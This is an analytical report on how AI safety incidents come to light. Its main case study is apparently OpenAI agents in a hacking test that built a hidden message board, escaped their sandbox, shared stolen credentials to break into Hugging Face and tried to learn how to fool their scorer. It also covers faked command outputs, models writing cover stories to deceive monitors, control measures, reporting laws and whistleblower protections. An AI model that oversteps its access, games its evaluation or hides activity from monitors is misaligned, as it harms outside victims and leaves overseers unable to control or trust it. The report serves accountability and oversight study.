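Government evaluators can survive without a company's tokens or donations, but CAISI, the US evaluator, needs the company's consent. CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, published its first evaluation in 2024. It and its British counterpart had jointly tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release.

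The two institutes gave fairly specific results. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that the model completed 90% of the cyber tasks meant for non-experts and 36% of those at apprentice level. With special software tools, it did better than human experts in some biology tests. The testers also got it to give answers that its safeguards should have prevented. They compared it with an earlier version and two OpenAI models, so readers could tell whether the scores were unusual.

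Scores like these are a useful measure of what a model can do in a test, but they leave out most of what METR's pilot examined, such as how staff use a model and whether anyone would notice if it misbehaved. UK AISI has since published findings on behavior too, such as counts of unsanctioned actions in cyber tests. A government can also have its own reasons to withhold findings. A working method for attacking a power grid is as dangerous in a government report as in a company's, and the public would not see the results of any classified test.

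Illinois's compulsory audits, which begin in January 2028, will go further than any of these arrangements in one respect, because an AI company can't silently withdraw from a legal duty. But a company with a weak safety plan can still pass if it follows the plan. For example, if the plan calls for a staff survey on how much a model speeds up research, an auditor could pass the company for carrying out the survey, even if the survey revealed very little about the risk, as Anthropic's did in February 2026.

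## Security incidents: how they became known and how late

Evaluators need a company's permission to look inside it, but a security incident can become public without that permission if it harms an outsider who notices and discloses it. In July 2026 Hugging Face announced a break-in that turned out to have been carried out by OpenAI's agents. Most of the other incidents below became public when the company responsible reported them, often months later.

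| Incident | Date | How it came out | Disclosure lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker in OpenAI's internal messaging system | Early 2023 | OpenAI told its staff in April 2023, and the New York Times told the public on July 4, 2024 | More than 14 months |
| Breaches of three organizations by Anthropic's models | From April 2026 | Anthropic announced them on July 30 | Three to four months for the earliest |
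| Forbidden messages and internet use by OpenAI's agents | From May 12, 2026 | An OpenAI team noticed in late May, and OpenAI told the public on August 5 | 85 days |
| Intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal | June 18, 2026 | The Australian government learned of it on September 10 | At least 84 days |
| Attack on Hugging Face | July 11–13, 2026 | Hugging Face noticed it and announced it on July 16, and OpenAI admitted its part on July 21 | 5 days, or 10 until the public knew who was responsible |
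| Internet access during an OpenAI training run | September 20, 2026 | OpenAI reported it by September 25 | 5 days at most |

In 2023, a hacker copied details of OpenAI's technology from a forum where employees discussed their work, according to the New York Times' *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets, Raising Fears That China Could, Too* (2024). Executives told the staff and the board, but not the public or the FBI, because they reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer data and was probably a private individual with no link to a foreign government. Since no customer had a reason to complain, the incident became public only because people who knew about it talked to a reporter. Google also confirmed an incident of its own only after the press had reported it.

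The attack on Hugging Face seems to have made companies more willing to report their own cases. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a series of admissions that followed it, including one about the hacking of an Australian government website. Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic announced that its models had breached three organizations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the breaches happened during misconfigured tests and that one of the models was internal.

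### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill in which an AI must break into a program and bring back a secret string of characters as proof. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it relied on sandboxes to keep the agents off the internet and apart from each other. Many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other during the attack were among those 198.

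OpenAI had several warnings. Its technical report dates the earliest to late May, when an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others through a server meant for software packages, and saw agents using the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym agents and found they were using the server as a message board, but the people on call advised that the test could continue. By July 5 the agents had taken control of the server and overloaded it until it failed. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the message board, and restarted its hacking tests on July 7. The leaders who handled the July 5 failure didn't know that the message board existed or why it mattered.

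A day after the restart, agents had set up a new message board and regained internet access. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, shared them with each other, and broke into the company's production systems between July 11 and 13. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process users' datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with an alarm system that uses AI to separate real threats from routine activity. It closed the security holes, told the police and published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16. The company used its own AI agents to review more than 17,000 recorded actions, so it knew a good deal about what the attackers had done. It knew that they were AI agents but not who ran them, and suggested that the model was either a commercial one with its safeguards broken or an open-weight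 one. Most of the attackers ran on a research model available only within OpenAI, so Hugging Face was unlikely to identify it through further analysis.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19, OpenAI received an alert about strange activity in its systems, which at first seemed unrelated. On July 20, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack, and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this exchange his favorite detail of the story. OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement on July 21.

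If the agents had attacked only OpenAI, the public might never have heard about any of this. Between July 13 and 19, they took over a cluster of OpenAI's research computers. OpenAI says this had no effect on its customers or products, so nobody outside the company would have noticed.

### What the investigators could see

OpenAI let two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, study how the agents had behaved. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between July 29 and August 16. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board, and interviews with nine OpenAI researchers. They used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

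They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. About 95% ran on the internal research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

METR and Redwood also corrected the usual explanation of the agents' motive. They concluded from the agents' reasoning that most wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. These agents had already worked out how to produce the secret strings, but feared that the scorer would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the attack could not have raised their scores. In July, Fortune (2026) had reported that the agents were looking for the test's answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought that the agent "wasn't trying to break things." The difference matters because a developer can remove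 a leaked answer from a test fairly easily, while agents that tamper with scoring could undermine any test.

OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out that this left gaps, OpenAI gave them 1,196, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. To check how much was still missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They estimate that the agents in their collection wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages.

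The transcripts were too long for the three investigators to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, do most of the reading. They caught it making mistakes and accepting the agents' view of events too readily, and they couldn't rule out that it had lied to them. The agents had also faked the output of some commands in over 7% of the transcripts, although every case the investigators found was a small, obvious experiment. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, agents had enough control of the server to edit it, though the investigators thought it unlikely that the agents had changed anything important.

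OpenAI also decided what the investigators could examine. Their agreement covered seven questions about the agents' behavior between June 26 and July 13, and nearly all the transcripts dated from July 7 or later. Greenblatt's summary under the same title (2026) lists topics outside the agreement, including the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. The agreement also did not cover the missed warnings of May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported those warnings from OpenAI's technical report, which METR and Redwood did not see before publication. OpenAI used the security firm CrowdStrike to validate its key findings, but CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI's lawyers.

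OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the METR report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in the private version, and removed some background on how the research model was trained and used. METR could state whether OpenAI had removed anything important without acknowledgment, and reported that OpenAI had not. METR also admits that it considered future investigations while negotiating the text, because a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after an incident.

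METR has called for more access than it got in this investigation. According to The Decoder, METR thinks an independent investigator needs, among other things, to be able to run the models involved, reproduce the behavior and search the training data for similar cases. METR could not run the research model because OpenAI had locked it away after the attack, reportedly from its own researchers too. This was sensible for security, but it meant that nobody could test how the model would have behaved with a more harmful goal. The report is still a far better study of what the agents did that week than outsiders could have produced alone, but it provides little basis for judging how OpenAI let the attack happen.

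### Incidents without an outside witness

Hugging Face had the staff and computing power to detect the attack and reconstruct it. A small business might have missed it, or blamed an ordinary criminal. Even Hugging Face may not notice everything. On May 26, other OpenAI agents used the credentials of six Hugging Face users to create a repository on the site. OpenAI described this incident in its August report and found no link to the July attack. The report also mentions another company whose service the agents misused, but identifies it only as "Organization 1". If that company hasn't spoken publicly, outsiders can't ask for its account.

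Theft of model weights is much harder to notice because the owner still has the original. A thief, especially a foreign state, would usually want to keep the theft secret. No customer loses anything, so nobody outside the company has a reason to complain. The company might notice unusually large data transfers, but it would then have to decide, as OpenAI did in 2023, whether to disclose a breach, and it would have a strong commercial reason not to.

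An insider who misuses a model may leave even less evidence. Transformer describes a hypothetical employee who gets a well-behaved model to pass its own weights to a foreign government. The employee already has permission to use the model, so much of this activity could look like normal work. Unless a monitoring system flags it, the most likely witness is a colleague, so it matters whether whistleblower laws protect that colleague.

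When a company contains a failure internally, the public learns of it only if the company decides to report it, as OpenAI eventually did with the long-running model that posted its work on GitHub. Other such failures may never have been reported. California has sued OpenAI, and ITPro reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack on Hugging Face one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Bonta is a party to the case, and no court has tested his count. The count also depends on what he includes, since a blocked attempt to reach the internet is much less serious than a break-in at another company. But if even half of the 80 were serious, the incidents in the table are a small part of the total.

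### Why known incidents can't simply be counted

Suppose that *N* incidents happen and each has the same chance *p* of becoming public. The expected number of known incidents is *pN*, so if *K* are known, a rough estimate of the total is

*N* ≈ *K* / *p*

With six known incidents, the total is about 12 if half of all incidents become public, but about 120 if only one in 20 does. The estimate depends entirely on *p*, the share of incidents that become public, which nobody has measured for frontier AI companies.

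The chance that an incident becomes public also depends on the kind of incident. It may be fairly high for an attack on a company like Hugging Face and close to zero for a quiet theft of weights. If *N* thefts happen and each independently has a chance *p* of becoming public, the probability that none does is (1 − *p*)^*N*. With ten thefts and *p* at 50%, that probability is about 0.1%, so silence would be good evidence that there had not been ten. With *p* at 10%, it is about 35%, so silence would be very weak evidence.

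A rise in reports is also hard to interpret. After the attack, OpenAI searched millions of old training and test records with monitors it had improved to detect this kind of behavior. Such a search finds more incidents even if the models behave no worse. The many admissions in the summer of 2026 could reflect more misbehavior, a more thorough search, or both.

Outsiders could estimate *p* if two groups searched the same records independently. Suppose a company finds 20 incidents, an auditor finds 10, and 5 appear on both lists. The company found half of the auditor's incidents, so it probably found about half of all incidents, which puts the total near 40. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. It underestimates the total if both groups tend to miss the same kind of incident, as they probably would with a skillful insider. METR and Redwood did something similar on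 a small scale when they traced the 100 random messages to their authors, but they could do so only because OpenAI had given them two separate records of the same events.

### What companies must report

California, New York and the European Union all require developers to report some incidents. Kwon and Casper compare the deadlines, and the table also shows what the rules cover and who sees the reports.

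| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027) | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of weights, or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Much the same as California | Deaths, serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of weights |
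| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Two to 15 days depending on the harm, and five for a cybersecurity breach |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in an emergency | Department of Financial Services | European AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
| What the public sees | An annual summary without company names, from 2027 | Possibly something in the regulator's annual report, from 2028 | No duty to publish |

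The American definitions are narrow. Transformer quotes Mackenzie Arnold, who works on AI law, as saying that the attack on Hugging Face "(seemingly) wouldn't qualify" under the laws of California, New York or Illinois. The attack injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. California's rule on deception comes closest to covering it, since agents faked parts of their records and looked for ways to fool the scorer. But METR and Redwood found that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. The rule also excludes deception in a test designed to bring it out. That exclusion may not apply, because ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, but OpenAI could still argue that the episode didn't show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

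Oddly, the California law requires a company to report the theft of model weights as a theft only if it leads to death or injury, which might happen years later or never be traced back to the stolen model. The European Code covers the theft itself, as well as cyberattacks that involve a company's models. Kwon and Casper note that the Code's duty to report serious incidents applies throughout a model's life. The attack on Hugging Face therefore looks reportable in Europe, since OpenAI has signed the Code and one of the models involved was already on sale. It is less clear whether the duty would also cover an attack carried out only by an unreleased model in California.

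Even a wider definition would not help if a company failed to recognize what it had found. Suppose OpenAI had been required to report the activity its staff traced on June 27. A 72-hour deadline would have expired on June 30, eleven days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. A 15-day deadline would have expired on July 12, in the middle of the attack. But the people on call did not consider the activity serious enough to stop the test, so they probably wouldn't have reported it either.

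California also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents. A victim like Hugging Face could file such a report, though in July it could not have told the state which company was responsible.

### How soon to tell whom

Companies have good security reasons to hold back some details, because describing an unfixed flaw helps other attackers. OpenAI privately told JFrog, which makes the package software, about one such flaw on July 6 so that JFrog could work on it before attackers heard of it. Hugging Face closed the holes the agents had used before it published anything. Early accounts can also be wrong, as the guesses about the model and the motive were in this case.

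None of this justifies keeping the whole incident secret. Hugging Face disclosed the attack three days after it ended, while still investigating whether the agents had reached customer data, and advised users to replace their access tokens. It did not need to know who had attacked it to give that advice. Disclosure also lets other AI companies know what to look for in their own tests, and Anthropic may have checked its tests after OpenAI's announcement.

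Victims have the strongest claim to early notice because they can limit the damage. The Australian government could not check the Medicare portal for an intrusion it had not heard about. If the company responsible discovered the intrusion only in September, the 84-day delay reflects poor monitoring. If the company knew earlier, it is hard to see a security reason for waiting, since it could have told officials privately.

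A sensible rule would require companies to tell victims at once, publish the basic facts within days, and publish technical details after the repairs. METR similarly suggests, according to The Decoder, that a narrow early investigation could establish the basic facts while a deeper one continues. But openness puts companies at a disadvantage. OpenAI published a frank account of its failures and now faces a lawsuit from California, while a company that never searched its old records has much less to be sued over. Earlier deadlines would work better if companies also had a duty to look for incidents, and if the penalties for concealing one were clearly heavier than the consequences of admitting it.

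### OpenAI's new safeguards

OpenAI's technical report of August 26 included a plan to isolate its research systems more tightly, monitor its models' reasoning more closely and set stricter requirements for alignment. The company's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, proposes that developers write a structured safety argument before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, and includes guidelines for investigating incidents. On November 18, 2026, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its safeguards from training to release.

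EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors its models in most internal and external uses, including every internal use that involves tools. Frontier models in training no longer have access to the live internet, and several layers of isolation separate them from other systems. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, adds that a new "Control Room" can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so. It is built into the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each research team building its own.

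The same announcement also discussed the September 20 incident, in which a model in training got around a network restriction and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. The company caught this failure itself and reported it within days, without pressure from an outside victim. This was a clear improvement on its handling of the May warnings.

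The wider monitoring probably matters more than the stop control, because the slow part in June was deciding to stop. A 35-second switch would not have helped on June 27, when staff had traced the activity and chose to let the test run. The new system will do better only if the people who read the alerts have clear instructions about when to use the switch and the authority to interrupt work that their colleagues want to finish.

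Outsiders may be able to check some of this. ITPro reports that OpenAI has signed agreements with four independent evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, will receive records of behavior that OpenAI's systems flagged and how the company responded. Those records should include failures that harmed no one outside the company, and Apollo could compare them with its own findings to estimate how many failures OpenAI misses.

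## Insiders and the press: what leaks and whistleblowers can establish

An employee may have watched a whole security incident happen and can tell a reporter the same evening, while the victim usually sees only the damage. On November 24, 2026, Mills, a reporter at Axios, published an article based on more than two dozen sources inside and outside OpenAI and Anthropic. The sources said that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models.

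The sources told her that these models were far more powerful than anything on sale and that staff found them hard, perhaps impossible, to control in tests. They said some models hid their reasoning or wrote a "cover story" in their chain of thought to satisfy the people monitoring them. Employees were debating whether to keep future models internal. Some wanted to stop training new ones, while others thought the problems were fixable. Several feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

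An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold models back even against its own interests. In the replies Mills printed, neither spokesperson disputed the main claims. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that the article has no response from executives to the charge about profits. The lack of a denial is weak evidence, because a company that avoids discussing unreleased models might give much the same answer whether the claims were true or false, and leaders of both companies were already calling publicly for slower development.

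### How far public evidence supports the claims

Other evidence supports the claim that the private models are ahead. METR saw the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models. Two days before the article, OpenAI published a pretraining graph that includes an internal model that improves on GPT-6.2.

The claim "far more powerful" is harder to confirm. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic's staff used Model 2 heavily for coding and generating data. Anthropic called it a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, but a smaller jump than from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. The company had no plans to release the model, which it described as one of many exploratory versions. So companies hold back some models for ordinary reasons. But Anthropic has since finished training two more models, and Mills's sources may have meant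 those.

Mills also cites the Riemann proof, which is weaker evidence because the version of Claude behind it may have been public.

The public record on containment is much stronger. It includes OpenAI's failures, from the GitHub post to the September incident, and sandbox escapes that Anthropic and Meta have reported, according to Axios. These incidents show that companies have repeatedly failed to contain their models. But they all happened before OpenAI announced its new safeguards in November, and outsiders cannot tell how well current safeguards contain the newest models.

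The claim about hidden reasoning has the least public support. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra is better at avoiding monitoring than earlier models, but a model can have that skill without using it in ordinary work. METR and Redwood read the raw reasoning behind the Hugging Face attack and found that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. Later models may well behave differently. To find out, an outsider would need both their raw chains of thought and other evidence of what they were doing, because reasoning written to mislead can look honest.

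Several insiders have expressed similar fears under their own names. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition in July for an international framework that could slow development. The worry is common, though someone can support a slowdown without believing that a particular model is too dangerous to release.

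Outsiders cannot determine whether executives would put profits first. Both companies have paused or delayed work at some cost, which is evidence against the charge, but they have also kept releasing models, including GPT-6.2 Astra a week before the article came out.

### Why 24 sources may be one observation

Having many sources makes a story more convincing only if they learned about the matter separately. Suppose 24 employees tell a reporter that a model hid its reasoning in a test. If they all heard this at the same staff meeting, they can confirm what the presenter said, but not whether the presenter read the test results correctly.

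A little probability makes the difference clear. Let *L* be how many times likelier a source is to make a claim if it is true than if it is false, and let *k* be the number of independent observations behind the claim. Then

odds after hearing the sources = odds before × *L*^*k*

If a reader starts at even odds and *L* is 2, three people who each watched a different test raise the odds to 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. Twenty-four such people would make the claim practically certain. But if all 24 are repeating one presentation, *k* is 1 and the odds are only 2 to 1, or 67%.

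In June 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sent employees a memo about limiting the release of a new model. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that The Information had obtained the memo's contents. Confirmation from many employees would have been excellent evidence that the memo was real. It would have added almost no support for Altman's account of OpenAI's talks with the government, because most of them knew about the talks only from him. An official who attended the talks could have corroborated that account better than another fifty employees.

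Mills's two dozen sources establish some claims better than others. Two dozen is a respectable number for describing the mood inside the companies, because each employee can report their own beliefs, although people who talk to reporters are probably more worried than their colleagues. For claims about the tests, only sources who ran them or read the records count as separate observers. Mills doesn't say how many of these she has, or how many of her sources work at either company.

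Business Today and Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* both retold the story from Axios, so their coverage adds no evidence beyond that one investigation. IBTimes UK adds a commentator, Andrew Curran, who wrote that attitudes among people he knew at AI companies began to shift in June, but he may know some of the same people as Mills.

Leaked documents are often easier to check than testimony because everyone can read the same words, though a draft can exaggerate too. In spring 2026, a data leak at Anthropic exposed drafts about an unreleased model that the company considered its most powerful yet. Fortune broke the story and Anthropic confirmed that the model existed, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms leaked model marks a step change in reasoning*. The drafts described the model's hacking skills, its high running costs and the plan to start with a small group of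 customers. Readers could compare these details with Anthropic's April 7 announcement of Claude Mythos Preview. Because of the leak, the public learned of the model's existence less than 42 days after staff began using it.

### What insiders know and why they talk

AI companies restrict what their employees can see, so someone who works at OpenAI hasn't necessarily witnessed everything it does. Even the leaders who dealt with its server failure in July didn't know about the agents' message board. Seniority also matters. KEYT, a California television station, described Coxon as relatively junior and noted that his post attracted attention after Hubinger, who is more senior, responded. Coxon can give a good account of conversations with his colleagues, but he probably knows little about what Anthropic's executives plan to do with a model.

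Employees who talk can lose their jobs and possibly their shares, and other AI companies may hesitate to hire them. These risks keep many people quiet and make those who do speak somewhat more believable. Anthropic's staff had a new reason to stay quiet in November, because the company had listed its shares five days before the article appeared and public alarm could reduce their value.

Sources' motives and prior beliefs can make them less reliable. Someone who has lost an argument about releasing a model may hope to win it in the press. People who believed AI was dangerous before they joined a safety team may read an ambiguous test as confirmation. Coxon wrote that senior staff tone down their language in public and express fear in private, which suggests that anonymous sources can be more candid than named ones. But anonymity also lets sources exaggerate with less risk to their reputations.

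Some employee statements aren't independent of the company. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the language of the July petition, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signatures may be sincere, but an employee risks much less by signing a petition that suits the chief executive than by signing one that attacks him.

Reporters then have to judge technical claims that they can't test. An early version of Mills's article credited an OpenAI model with "solutions to hundreds of math proofs", which makes little sense, and a later version changed this to proofs for hundreds of problems. That slip was harmless and easy to spot, but a reader has no similar way to spot a mistake about containment. "Impossible to contain" could describe a model that escapes in most tests or one that escaped once through a badly configured network. Early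 press accounts of the Hugging Face attack got the agents' motive wrong, a more serious mistake that readers could not have caught.

Press reports can still force companies to confirm things, as Google did with one of its security incidents. They work best when the reporter asks the company about a specific event, and the company then has to confirm it, deny it or visibly avoid the question.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

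Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticize the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused to sign a lifelong one. He risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity (shares he had already earned), according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). After the press exposed the practice, OpenAI told former employees they could keep their equity.

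In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because they mainly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks the employees feared were not illegal. The letter asked companies to drop non-disparagement terms, set up anonymous channels for reporting risks, and tolerate public disclosure if those channels failed.

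In the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *OpenAI insiders warn of ‘reckless’ race for dominance* (2024), Kokotajlo said that several signers who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names because they feared retaliation. OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial.

Insiders now speak more openly. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) described employees leaving both companies in a single week of February, including an OpenAI researcher who cited ethical concerns. Hubinger went further by speaking while he still worked at Anthropic. It probably helped that his chief executive was also about to call for slower development. Employees whose complaints are less welcome may still be in a weak position. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said that she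 had discriminated against a male employee and that the firing was unrelated to her objections. She denies the accusation. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and Sayidali and colleagues argue that this uncertainty is itself a warning to the remaining employees.

### What the law protects

California's SB 53 includes the main American protection written for AI employees. The EU's whistleblower directive covers people who report breaches of the AI Act, and the European AI Office accepts anonymous reports online. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would go further than SB 53. It was still pending on November 5, 2026, after Grassley tried in September to pass it by unanimous consent, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

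| | California (SB 53) | EU whistleblower directive | Federal bill (pending) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former workers, contractors and others who learn of a breach through work | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| Which disclosures | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Security weaknesses, violations of federal law, and failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger |
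| To whom | The state attorney general, federal authorities, superiors, or colleagues with power to investigate | The company or the authorities, and the public in some cases | Mainly the government and the company |
| Does it protect a report to a journalist? | No | Sometimes, for example when the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent | Apparently not |
| A report of lawful but dangerous conduct? | Only if the danger is catastrophic | Generally no | Yes |
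| A report by a contractor? | No | Yes | Yes |

Neither American measure would clearly have protected Mills's sources when they talked to her. SB 53 protects a covered safety researcher who reports to the attorney general, but not one who gives the same report to Axios. It may not protect an engineer on a product team in either case. The sources' main protection is therefore anonymity, which also prevents readers from finding out who saw what.

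Sayidali and colleagues examine dangerous but lawful conduct by asking whether the law would have protected an OpenAI employee who foresaw the breakout that led to the attack on Hugging Face and warned the government. They conclude that the answer is unclear. A break-in at one company falls far short of SB 53's threshold for a catastrophic risk. However, they overlook that SB 53 also protects covered employees who report violations of SB 53 itself. An employee who knew that OpenAI was ignoring its own published safety framework could report that without proving that lives were at risk.

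The federal bill would help most here. Its standard, a "substantial and specific danger", has long protected federal employees, and the courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe. The bill would also stop companies from using arbitration clauses to keep these disputes out of public view. It offers no reward, whereas the Securities and Exchange Commission can pay people who report securities fraud. Now that Anthropic's shares are listed, an employee who thinks the company has misled investors about safety may also have a case under securities law.

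Contractors need protection too, since they see behavior during training and testing that the public doesn't. Legal 500 reads Grassley's bill as covering them. Sayidali and colleagues say contractors are covered by a nearly identical version, which Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed in June as an amendment to the annual defense bill. If Congress passes either one, contractors' protection will depend heavily on the final wording.

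New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections, as Kwon and Casper noted in January 2026, but the state's general labor law, unusually, protects some reports of danger that involve no violation. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that a House package would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules and might reach a vote in December. The draft has its own whistleblower provisions, so California's employees could gain or lose protection depending on the text.

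The European rules give the most protection to someone who goes public, but they cover only reports about breaches of EU law. Some dangerous conduct would count as a breach, because the AI Act requires developers of the strongest models to assess and reduce serious risks. A worker OpenAI dismissed in San Francisco probably couldn't rely on the European rules.

### The case for confidentiality

Companies have good reasons to stop employees from publishing whatever they like. Some details would help rivals or attackers, and an employee who sees only part of a project may not realize which ones. Leaks can also damage safety work. If researchers expect every worried message to appear in the press, they will write fewer, and the next person to investigate a problem will have fewer records to work from. In government work, revealing classified information can also be a crime.

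These reasons justify keeping particular facts secret, but not the agreement OpenAI asked Kokotajlo to sign, which would have stopped him from criticizing the company even using public information. They are also weak reasons to punish someone for reporting confidentially to an official, who can investigate without telling a competitor anything. The "Right to Warn" signers accepted that companies could protect genuine trade secrets, so the two sides are closer than the dispute over exit agreements suggests.

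After Mills's article, Representative Greg Casar of Texas said Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees. A congressional committee could question them separately and in private, ask each one which model they meant and what they had seen themselves, and then demand the test records from the companies.

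## Government contracts: what procurement records and court filings show

US agencies have to account for the public money they spend, so their deals with AI companies leave records that private deals don't. These records show fairly well who agreed to pay whom, but much less about which models an agency received, what safeguards those models had and how officials used them. In the case of the Pentagon and Anthropic, many of those details became public only because the two had a dispute in early 2026 and went to court.

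### The paper trail

| Record | What it reveals | What it usually omits |
|---|---|---|
| Award notice | The company, the agency, a sentence or two on the purpose, and the most the agency may pay | The exact model, its safeguards and the terms of use |
| Spending database | Money committed to each contractor, with dates and later changes | Classified contracts, and much of what a contractor buys from other companies |
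| Budget request | What an agency wants to spend on each program next year, and why | Which company will get the money, and details of classified programs |
| Freedom-of-information request | Contracts, emails and reports, often with passages removed | Classified information and companies' confidential information |
| Inspector general's report | Whether an agency followed its own rules, based on its internal files | Classified findings, and anything the inspector general chose not to examine |
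| Court filing | Contract terms, emails and sworn statements | Sealed material, and facts that neither side needs for its case |

Anyone can look up award notices, budget requests and spending data online, although the Pentagon's spending data appears about 90 days late. Congress decides how much money to grant, so an agency may not receive what it requests. A program labeled "artificial intelligence" may also pay for chips, staff and data storage, so its budget is a poor measure of how much an agency uses frontier models.

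The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request an agency's records, subject to nine exemptions. The two that matter most for AI contracts are Exemption 1, which covers properly classified information, and Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that a company has given the government. The Supreme Court made Exemption 4 easier to use in a 2019 case about grocery sales data, ruling that an agency need not show that publication would seriously harm the company. It is enough that the company normally keeps the information private and gave it to the government on the understanding that it would stay private. An AI company could argue that its prices, usage terms and descriptions of safeguards all qualify.

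An inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog, can read files that a reporter can't. But the defense secretary can stop an audit that involves military operations or intelligence, and then has to explain the decision to Congress.

### What $200 million bought

In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The government can spend far less than that ceiling. The Pentagon had already published a notice of OpenAI's agreement in June, and had committed only about $2 million to it at signing, or 1% of the ceiling.

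Anthropic's agreement was for two years, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the most detailed public account of the company's government work. Even with good spending data, it is hard to tell how much the Pentagon has spent on Claude, because the Pentagon gets it through the platforms of Anthropic's partners, and defense contractors build it into their own products. A search for payments to Anthropic would miss the money that went to those companies. It would also miss free work, such as in 2026, when Anthropic gave government partners access to its Mythos model and helped national security customers secure important software at no charge.

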